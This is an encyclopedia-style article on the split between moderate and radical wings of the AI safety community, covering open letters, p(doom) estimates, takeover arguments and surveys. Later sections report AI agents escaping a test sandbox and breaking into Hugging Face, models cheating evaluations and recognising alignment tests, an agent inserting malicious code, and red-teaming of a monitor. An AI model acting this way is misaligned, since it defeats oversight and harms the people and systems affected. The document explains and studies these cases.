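# Moderates and radicals in the AI safety community

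## Who the two wings are and how they separated

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Much of their technical work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Many think that a powerful enough misaligned system would pose an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. Members' personal estimates of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, known as "p(doom)", vary widely.

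They also disagree about what to do. Moderates want to make AI development safer through steps that companies and governments might accept now, such as safety research, testing and disclosure rules. Many of them work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Radicals demand that frontier development stop or that governments ban superintelligence. The labels describe only what people demand, so a moderate can have a high p(doom) and a radical can be a Nobel laureate who never attends a protest. Accelerationists belong to neither wing and want AI developed faster, with little regulation. They and other critics call anyone in either wing who warns of extinction a "doomer", usually as an insult.

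### From a mailing list to an industry

The community grew out of a circle that wanted AI to arrive sooner. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would free humans from their biological limits. Its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined as a teenager; Nick Bostrom, later a philosopher at Oxford; and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. They called the moment when machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence the Singularity, and in 1998 Yudkowsky declared that reaching it as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. The rationalist community formed around his blog and his Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its members first developed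 many of the arguments about AI risk on LessWrong, the community's main forum.

The people who warned about AI and the people who built it knew each other from early on. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party after a conference, and within weeks Thiel gave DeepMind its first major investment. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015. Justen writes that they did so to prevent Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for worrying about AI to readers who had never read LessWrong.

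Large donors came more slowly. They belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and that first focused on global poverty. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the movement's richest grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 but changed his mind over the following years. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since directed more than $530 million to it, according to Justen. Machine-learning researchers arrived in the same period. Paul Christiano, a prolific writer on LessWrong, also helped lead the development of the technique companies use to train models on human preferences, so his safety work partly overlapped with the industry's product work.

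The founding of Anthropic in 2021 turned a difference in temperament into a quarrel. Its founders were seven senior OpenAI employees who reportedly left because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough. People near Open Philanthropy tended to see a cautious developer that could study frontier models from the inside and shame its competitors into better commitments. People near Yudkowsky saw another company building the technology it warned about. Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving funds his employer, a centre for AI journalism, so readers may want to discount his account of the funder's motives a little, though the outline of the quarrel does not depend on that account.

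After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the argument spread beyond online forums. In 2023 campaigners founded PauseAI, which gave people who wanted AI stopped an organisation to join. The group demands a halt to frontier AI development and holds public protests under its own rules of conduct.

### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's answer to it

The separation can be traced through the signatories of three public statements, each of which made a different demand. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium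 if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. A week later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it was not asking anyone to halt AI research in general or to withdraw products already on the market.

Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories at the start, among them Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern machine learning, signed, as his institute, Mila, confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. So did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), who explained his reasons on the BBC, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*. A year later, Aguirre (2024)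 put the total above 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

Yudkowsky also refused to sign, because he thought the letter's organisers were "asking for too little". In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that six months would be better than nothing, but he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Otherwise, he predicted, "everyone will die". The article came up at a White House press briefing within days.

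Effective altruists were divided over *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. In the forum thread on the article, one reader was pleased that the warning had reached Washington at all. Another was appalled that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers, and told fellow members to take seriously the movement's own cautions against naive utilitarian reasoning. Yudkowsky was proposing how states should enforce an agreement, not that private citizens should attack anything. But his position became the most radical in the debate, and people who supported a six-month pause now had to say how far theirs was from it.

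### One sentence that nearly everyone could sign

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, asked for much less in its *Statement on AI Risk*. The single-sentence statement ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Signing it did not mean endorsing a pause, a law or any other particular measure.

That was enough to bring both wings together. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as signatories alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. It also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, writers of standard textbooks, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Statement on AI Extinction*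 put the number of signatories at about 350. Meta's leaders had not signed, and The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted the absence of Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist. LessWrong readers also noticed that the list did not include Andrew Ng, from whom many of them had learned machine learning, or Bostrom, whose name was missing from the pause letter too.

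Commenters in that thread saw at once that seeking broad support limited what the statement could say, because each added claim makes it more likely that someone you want will refuse to sign. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed and then posted something close to a retraction, explaining that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". Other signatories may have done the same. Still, the list is good evidence that in May 2023 the heads of three frontier companies were willing to publicly call extinction a risk worth a global effort, though it doesn't show what effort they would have accepted.

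### The statement that divided them

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public clearly supports building it and most scientists in the field agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported more than 50,000. By the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute's count was 134,015.

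Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, all signed the call for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories, and also lists a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. So did two members of the community's radical wing, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Nate Soares of MIRI, although Soares would have written a different text.

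The company heads did not sign this time. Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, reports that he offered the statement to the chief executive of every US frontier AI company and that none signed. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, was in a position to know. He adds that someone at one of the top companies told him they would sign if they did not fear for their career. People signed all three statements as individuals, so a safety organisation's absence shows only in its leaders not having signed.

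*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a forum post, pointed out that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had each said they would slow down if they could, or wished for more time. The statement's general prohibition would bind every company, so it is closer to a conditional pause, in which a company halts if its rivals do too, than to a unilateral one, in which it halts whatever they do. Opposition to a unilateral pause is therefore a weak reason for an executive not to sign. An executive who doubts that any government could enforce the prohibition has a better reason.

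Even the signatories read the text differently. According to Hardin, Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", merely a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) placed it between the two texts of 2023. He considered it more prescriptive than the extinction sentence but, unlike the pause letter, it leaves ordinary AI development alone until someone is about to build something that might plausibly be a superintelligence. He observed that its loudest opponents think this is years away, so on their own view the prohibition would change little in the meantime.

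Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter but was glad at first that it existed, which he now considers a mistake. He writes that opponents have for years used the letter "as a club" against anyone who raises the dangers of future AI, as though all such people had wanted a pause in 2023. Scholars of social movements call this a radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. This is one participant's impression, and he gives no measurements.

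The "until proven safe" clause, which was supposed to soften the demand, put some people off. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that any real version of the prohibition would need a global body with essentially unchecked power. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said he would have kept quiet about a plain "we shouldn't do this ever", but the clause worried him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had supposed that the clause was there to win over people like Ball.

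### Camp A and Camp B

Tegmark concluded from the signatures that there were two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism or China or the absence of regulation, so their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B says "don't race", because it thinks the result would be uncontrollable or tyrannical or would kill everyone. Tegmark also found that Camp A leans towards voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those the US Food and Drug Administration applies to medicines, which nobody may sell until independent experts have approved them. People often asked him whether he was "a boomer or a doomer", and he complained that most people, including top decision-makers, did not know of the distinction and thought one could only be for AI or against it.

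Many LessWrong readers of the post did not recognise themselves in it. One was annoyed that Tegmark had missed a common position: to try for strong global coordination, to invest in safety in case coordination fails, and not to expect a relatively responsible developer to stop on its own. This person shares Camp B's goal but prepares for the world Camp A expects. Tegmark's scheme has no place for this position, which is a serious omission because it is roughly the considered view of many moderates.

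*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply by a self-described pessimist about alignment, offers a different division. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People choose between them by judging which is more likely to work, and can still hope the other succeeds. The writer also argues that Plan 2 gets far more money, so even people who place more hope in Plan 2 may think extra effort on Plan 1 would do more good. In the writer's view, sincere people who work on Plan 2 hold back from Plan 1 because they mix with others who want status and have convinced themselves that they must build superintelligence first. The writer expects that a loud demand to pick a side will push these two groups closer together.

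The two plans can conflict, as commenters under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* pointed out. Someone who trusts alignment research and has given up on stopping the race has a reason to want his own side to go faster. Others may think a pause would do harm, because it could become less stable the longer it lasted or require a bureaucracy that stifles useful AI work along with dangerous work. People with those beliefs will think Plan 1 is a bad plan and oppose it.

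People also disagreed about who belongs together in Camp B. Some of its members want superintelligence never to exist, and others want it delayed until someone can build it safely. One commenter under Tegmark's post placed three campaign groups, ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI, firmly in the camp and noted that they differ about what should follow a moratorium. Several people replied that this disagreement can wait, since both sides would recommend the same things for the next several years.

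Refusing to sign is a poor test of Camp A membership, as several people raised objections without saying they wanted a race. A commenter who works at OpenAI objected that nobody agrees on what "superintelligence" means. He said safety depends on transparency, and feared that a prohibition would drive companies and nations to develop AI in secret. He also urged any colleague who disagreed with him to sign, and expected no retaliation. Someone who had signed the extinction sentence in 2023 would gladly have accepted the new statement's first condition but objected to requiring public buy-in, pointing out that seatbelt laws and the smallpox vaccine were once unpopular. A third reader, who does lean towards Camp A, thought Yudkowsky had not worked out the hard part, a treaty wider than any now in force, and would have taken him more seriously had he modelled it on an existing arms-control agreement.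 *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* lists hesitations gathered from within the community, including that the person would not support a permanent ban.

The same uncertainty hangs over effective altruism. The member who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the movement's forum concluded "with dismay" that most of it was in Camp A. Another member answered with a forum poll of 39 votes:

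| Preferred policy | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate in a safe US lab | 5% |

About 60 per cent favoured some kind of halt. The first member replied that the money and influence lie with large donors and the movement's main institutions, and that none of them had taken part. Both members may be right. A sample of 39 volunteers is weak evidence, but it makes it harder to assume that ordinary members think as their funders do.

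### The dispute over names

The first person to reply to Tegmark's post agreed that his distinction was roughly real but objected to the title, fearing that asking people which side they are on would make the sides more solid than they were. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone brought up climate change, which became a marker of identity in the United States, so that doubt grew even as the evidence did. A sceptic replied that other countries had avoided this and that the analogy relied too heavily on American politics. Tegmark's defenders thought the division was overdue. One wrote that he disliked polarisation but disliked the prospect of his loved ones' deaths more, and that the post had broken up a "conflationary alliance" between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who do not.

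The argument predates all three statements. In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, sorted the field in *Reform AI Alignment* into an "Orthodox" wing close to Yudkowsky and a "Reform" wing closer to his own view. Among other things, he expected that even a misaligned AI would need a stable power supply and probably human allies before it threatened humanity. A critic in the forum thread *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* called the labels "purely harmful", useful only for tribal warfare, and complained that they made AI safety look like a religion. Another writer, in *Benefits/Risks of Scott Aaronson's Orthodox/Reform Framing*, suggested that a milder label lets newcomers take the arguments seriously without feeling that they have joined something too radical.

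Some people object to the word "radical". When a forum essay divided the community into "moderates" and "radicals", one reader called the second term out-grouping, said he couldn't think of a time when he would be happy to be called one, and suggested "marginalists" and "reformers" instead. Another argued that if everyone agreed AI was about to kill them, hardly anyone would call it radical to stop AI, however much political change that took. He is right that the word implies the danger is smaller than the people it describes believe. It is fair only as a measure of how far a demand is from present policy, and a demand can be very far from present policy and still be correct.

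### Credentials, demands and tactics

The labels mislead most when they treat a person's goals, methods and standing with outsiders as one thing, because the three vary independently.

| Person or group | Credentials | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel Prize, Turing Award; emeritus professor, Toronto | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Public statements |
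| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award; professor, Montréal | The same; also a six-month pause in 2023 | Public statements, research |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, Berkeley; textbook author | The same, which he reads as a safety requirement | Public statements |
| Max Tegmark | Professor, MIT | The same, with binding safety standards | Open letters, campaigning |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former OpenAI researcher | The same | Writing, public statements |
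| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder of MIRI; no university post | Indefinite worldwide shutdown | Articles and books |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Make extinction risk a global priority; did not sign the prohibition | Runs a frontier company |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind; Nobel Prize | The same as Amodei | Runs a frontier company |
| PauseAI | None as a group | Pause until development is safe | Lawful protest, lobbying |
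| Stop AI | None as a group | Permanent ban | Civil disobedience, including blockades |

Hinton and Hassabis have both won Nobel Prizes, but they disagree about the prohibition. Hinton's demand is much closer to PauseAI's than to what the company heads who signed the extinction statement with him want. Bengio signed all three statements, including the pause letter, which Mowshowitz found too flawed to sign and Yudkowsky found too timid. Neither Hinton nor Bengio fits a division of the dispute into experts and alarmists.

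## What they believe about the danger

Much of the disagreement about how likely a misaligned superintelligence is to kill everyone comes from different views of how much developers can learn from weaker systems before they build one they can't control. People who think developers can learn a lot tend to favour research and testing, while those who think the lessons won't carry over tend to want development stopped.

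### The case that anyone who builds it kills everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares make the radical case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument starts from the claim that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it. Soares explained this to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually trace the fault to some piece of code and fix it. The developers of a chatbot use huge amounts of computing power and data to adjust trillions of internal numbers repeatedly, until the machine can hold a conversation. They understand this process but not the machine it produces. When a chatbot called Sydney threatened a reporter, the program contained no instruction to threaten reporters that anyone could delete.

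Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour while training lasts. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. Humans later invented sweeteners that taste of sugar but supply almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that behaves helpfully in training could likewise turn out to want something nobody intended once it has new options.

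They believe an AI far more capable than humans would have a reason to take control whatever its goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch the system off. They think people would die because the AI used up what they need to live, not because it hated them.

The book also argues that engineers can't rely on trial and error to solve this problem, as they did with aircraft, because that method works only when they survive their errors. Developers can test an AI while it is too weak to overpower them, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. They can't test that safely, because nobody would get a second attempt if the test went wrong. The book compares the problem with space probes, which engineers cannot repair after launch and which have failed for reasons that tests on the ground missed.

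The title uses the word "anyone" because, if the argument is right, a careful company fails in the same way as a careless one. In *The Problem*, MIRI writes that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. If it comes this decade, MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe.

### The gradualist reply

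The best-known reply, Christiano's *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), predates the book and answers an essay in which Yudkowsky had already made most of these arguments. Christiano agreed with much of the essay, including that AI systems might deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that alignment has to work the first time a failure would be fatal. But he thought Yudkowsky repeatedly conflated that second claim with a much stronger one, that developers can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before then. He argued that researchers can produce small versions of alignment failures and find out which fixes work, as in any other field. He thought the larger difficulty was institutional, since nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the next system.

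He also expected AI to help with alignment research. A system could do useful work well before it was able to take over, and people usually find it easier to check a solution than to come up with one. Yudkowsky doubts that checking is easier in alignment, because a wrong idea can look right until it fails, and the ideas would come from a system that nobody yet has grounds to trust. OpenAI is betting on Christiano's view. It wants to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

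Gradualists of Christiano's kind accept that developers grow their systems rather than design them, and largely accept that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers want. But they think lessons from weaker systems can carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such lessons, even together with help from AI, will be good enough when the first failure leaves no chance to try again. The gradualist argument also depends on having enough time. People would have a lot of room for trial and error if they could study each of several generations of AI between today's models and superintelligence, but very little if the whole transition took a few months.

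Recent evidence on testing does not clearly favour either side. In November 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published a note on 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test can behave well in it and differently elsewhere, so good results are now weaker evidence of alignment. A month earlier, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. This is the kind of low-harm failure gradualists want to learn from, provided OpenAI fixes vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear.

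Christiano has less confidence in the reply than he once did. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a transcript of three lectures he gave in Toronto that November, argues that present training methods produce models that try to get high scores and increasingly cheat to do so. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He called the available fixes "promising but partial" and said developers may need to slow down or stop on the current path. Two of those fixes are having weaker models supervise stronger ones and monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he said nobody has yet shown that either works. He still thinks people can learn to control AI, but he doubts they can do it as fast as companies are now building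 it.

### What surveys can show

Yudkowsky and Christiano are unusually prominent, and there is little evidence about what everyone else in the community believes. The most detailed source, McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), is now old. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. He chose them for diversity of opinion and background, for seniority, and for how easily he could reach them.

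Takeover by a misaligned AI was the most common account of how a catastrophe might happen. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted it to some degree and two explicitly disagreed with it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions, or people gradually losing influence without any coup. David Krueger, one of the 17, thought the underlying problem was that humanity is bad at global coordination, and gave climate change as an example.

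McLean also asked how fast the change would come once AI could do AI research. Four people thought a very rapid jump likely and one thought it unlikely. Krueger thought the world could plausibly go from roughly normal to out-of-control superhuman systems in under a month, while Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. If either is right, gradualists would have far less time for testing than their argument suggests. Most people in this sample work on safety anyway, so believing in fast progress evidently doesn't lead everyone to demand a halt.

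Seven people accepted the takeover story, but that doesn't mean the other ten rejected it, because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone. He approached some MIRI staff, but none was available. His interviews therefore left out the people most likely to hold the radical view, although several interviewees criticised them. Everyone he spoke to already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously.

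Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a larger survey of a different population, 111 AI experts. Their views clustered around two pictures of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. About 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI would seek power and self-preservation whatever its final goal, although the book's case for takeover depends on it. The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

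In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This is good evidence that the fear extends well beyond the safety community. But both surveys sampled AI experts at large, so neither shows how people who work on safety full time divide between Yudkowsky's view and Christiano's.

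### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but around 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a shared channel, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

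Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would. The agents ended up in control of the computer cluster running their own evaluation, but they did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He expects that a much more capable system would find both steps easier. He does not treat the attack as peculiar to OpenAI's agents, and also cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to slip malicious code into a piece of open-source software.

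Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people don't believe such an incident could snowball. He thinks the danger is real but lists several ways it might end well. For example, an AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage.

OpenAI said it had changed how it tests and protects its agents. On the gradualist view, this is how the process should work: a dangerous tendency appeared in systems too weak to do lasting harm, outsiders investigated, and the company had a chance to fix it. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares will notice instead that a leading company failed to contain its agents while testing the very abilities that made them hard to contain, and that people found out because the agents were still clumsy enough to get caught.

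The attack is strong evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend, since nobody at OpenAI wanted agents that would break into another company to learn about a scoring system. It is much weaker evidence about whether the first failure of a superintelligence would be the last, because these agents weren't trying to keep control of anything after the test.

### The METR report on Anthropic

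From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic to see how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

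The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

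Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, bears directly on the gradualist reply. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a better model helps produce the next one sooner, and each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts work on its successor. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the investigation.

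Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Productivity gains also lead to smaller gains in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from before the report, put the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall progress, because engineering is only part of the labour and progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training.

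The largest weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and help rivals go faster. He accepted that the redaction makes METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that allowing for this cuts the speed-up to about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason, only the part Anthropic left visible. Nobody outside the two organisations can check whether he is right.

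Other data point to slower change. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published richer figures about its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October, the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew longer much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Naam thinks tests exaggerate progress because testers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. METR lists the same bias among the reasons its own estimate might be too high.

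### Whether moderates have become more alarmed

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. After METR's report, he said that he had been seriously wrong and called it a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Cotra said that some of the evidence, read naively, pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo, from the radical wing, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 and has described himself as "scared, sad, and angry".

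Christiano is the most useful case because he has given numerical estimates of the danger for years. *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* (Al-Sibai) reports one he gave on a podcast in 2023, and the Longterm Wiki summarises a LessWrong post containing another. Inc. Russia (2026) gives his figures from September 2026, the month he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The table compares them with estimates by Shlegeris, by Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, and by Hinton (from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque*, 2026).

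| Who and when | What they estimated | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover, no deadline | 22% | Longterm Wiki |
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover with many or most humans dead | 10–20% | Al-Sibai |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Extinction within 30 years | 10–20% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% | Inc. Russia |
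| Christiano, September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% | Inc. Russia |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% | Antena 3 |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Companies build superintelligence within one year | About 1 in 3 | Rodriguez |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover if developers build as fast as they can | About 1 in 2 | Christiano |

Hardly any two of these figures measure the same thing, though people often quote them side by side as "p(doom)". Hubinger's is for everyone dying, while Christiano's includes takeovers that leave people alive. Shlegeris's is only about when superintelligence arrives, although he thinks AIs would probably take over if it came that soon. The coin-flip estimate applies only if nobody slows down, and Christiano hopes the real probability is much lower.

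Allowing for those differences, Christiano's estimates have changed more in timing than in size. In 2023 he gave takeover a 22 per cent chance with no deadline. By September 2026 he put the chance at 15 per cent within three years. In November he declined to give an overall figure but called the three-year risk "high", and told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. That is vaguer than the 4 per cent he gave in September, but probably higher. He cited October's surge of AI results in mathematics and the news from METR and Anthropic about the pace of research as his two reasons for the change. He also said that nobody has a model or past cases from which to calculate such a probability, so every figure is an opinion.

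Hinton attended the lectures and called the shortened timescale terrifying. He planned to repeat the warning to a group of government leaders that week. In its August risk report, Anthropic had already raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company has since said in a stock-market filing that it has passed its own threshold for dramatically faster research, according to Rodriguez.

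These accounts may overstate how much opinion has shifted. Nobody has surveyed safety researchers before and after the METR report, and the people who announce a change of mind are probably those whose views changed most. They also know one another well; Cotra and Christiano are married. Mother Jones found that most of the community still expects the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes superintelligence in 2027 seriously but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. Outside the community, the AI researcher Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near term.

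People whose beliefs about the danger have changed are beginning to ask for different things as a result. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports that when Christiano joined the foundation's board in September, he said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Two months later, still on the board but speaking for himself, he said developers should probably slow down now, while they build the security and oversight they would need in order to stop later.

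## Working inside AI companies or refusing to

Safety researchers face a choice when a frontier AI company offers them a job. They can take it and try to make the company's work less dangerous, or they can refuse to help build something they think might kill everyone, and explain their refusal publicly.

### What a few people inside can win

In an essay on the advantages of working as a moderate, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that an AI company in a race will reject nearly anything that delays it by months, but may adopt a safeguard that takes little effort if someone asks for it specifically and can show that it works. On this view, a few employees who care about safety can get more done than you would expect from so small a group, without having to convince their bosses that extinction is likely. Two researchers from METR and Redwood did this kind of work when they spent three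 weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI can fix the weaknesses they found whatever its executives think about superintelligence.

Shlegeris also thinks the work improves a moderate's judgement. Someone who wants a company to change how it monitors its agents has to persuade engineers who know the system better than he does, and they will tell him when he is wrong. A campaigner who needs the backing of legislators or the public can win a lot of support with an argument that a specialist would refute, and may never learn that it was flawed. But specialists have interests too, and an engineer who owns shares in the company will probably be quicker to correct a claim that exaggerates the danger than one that plays it down.

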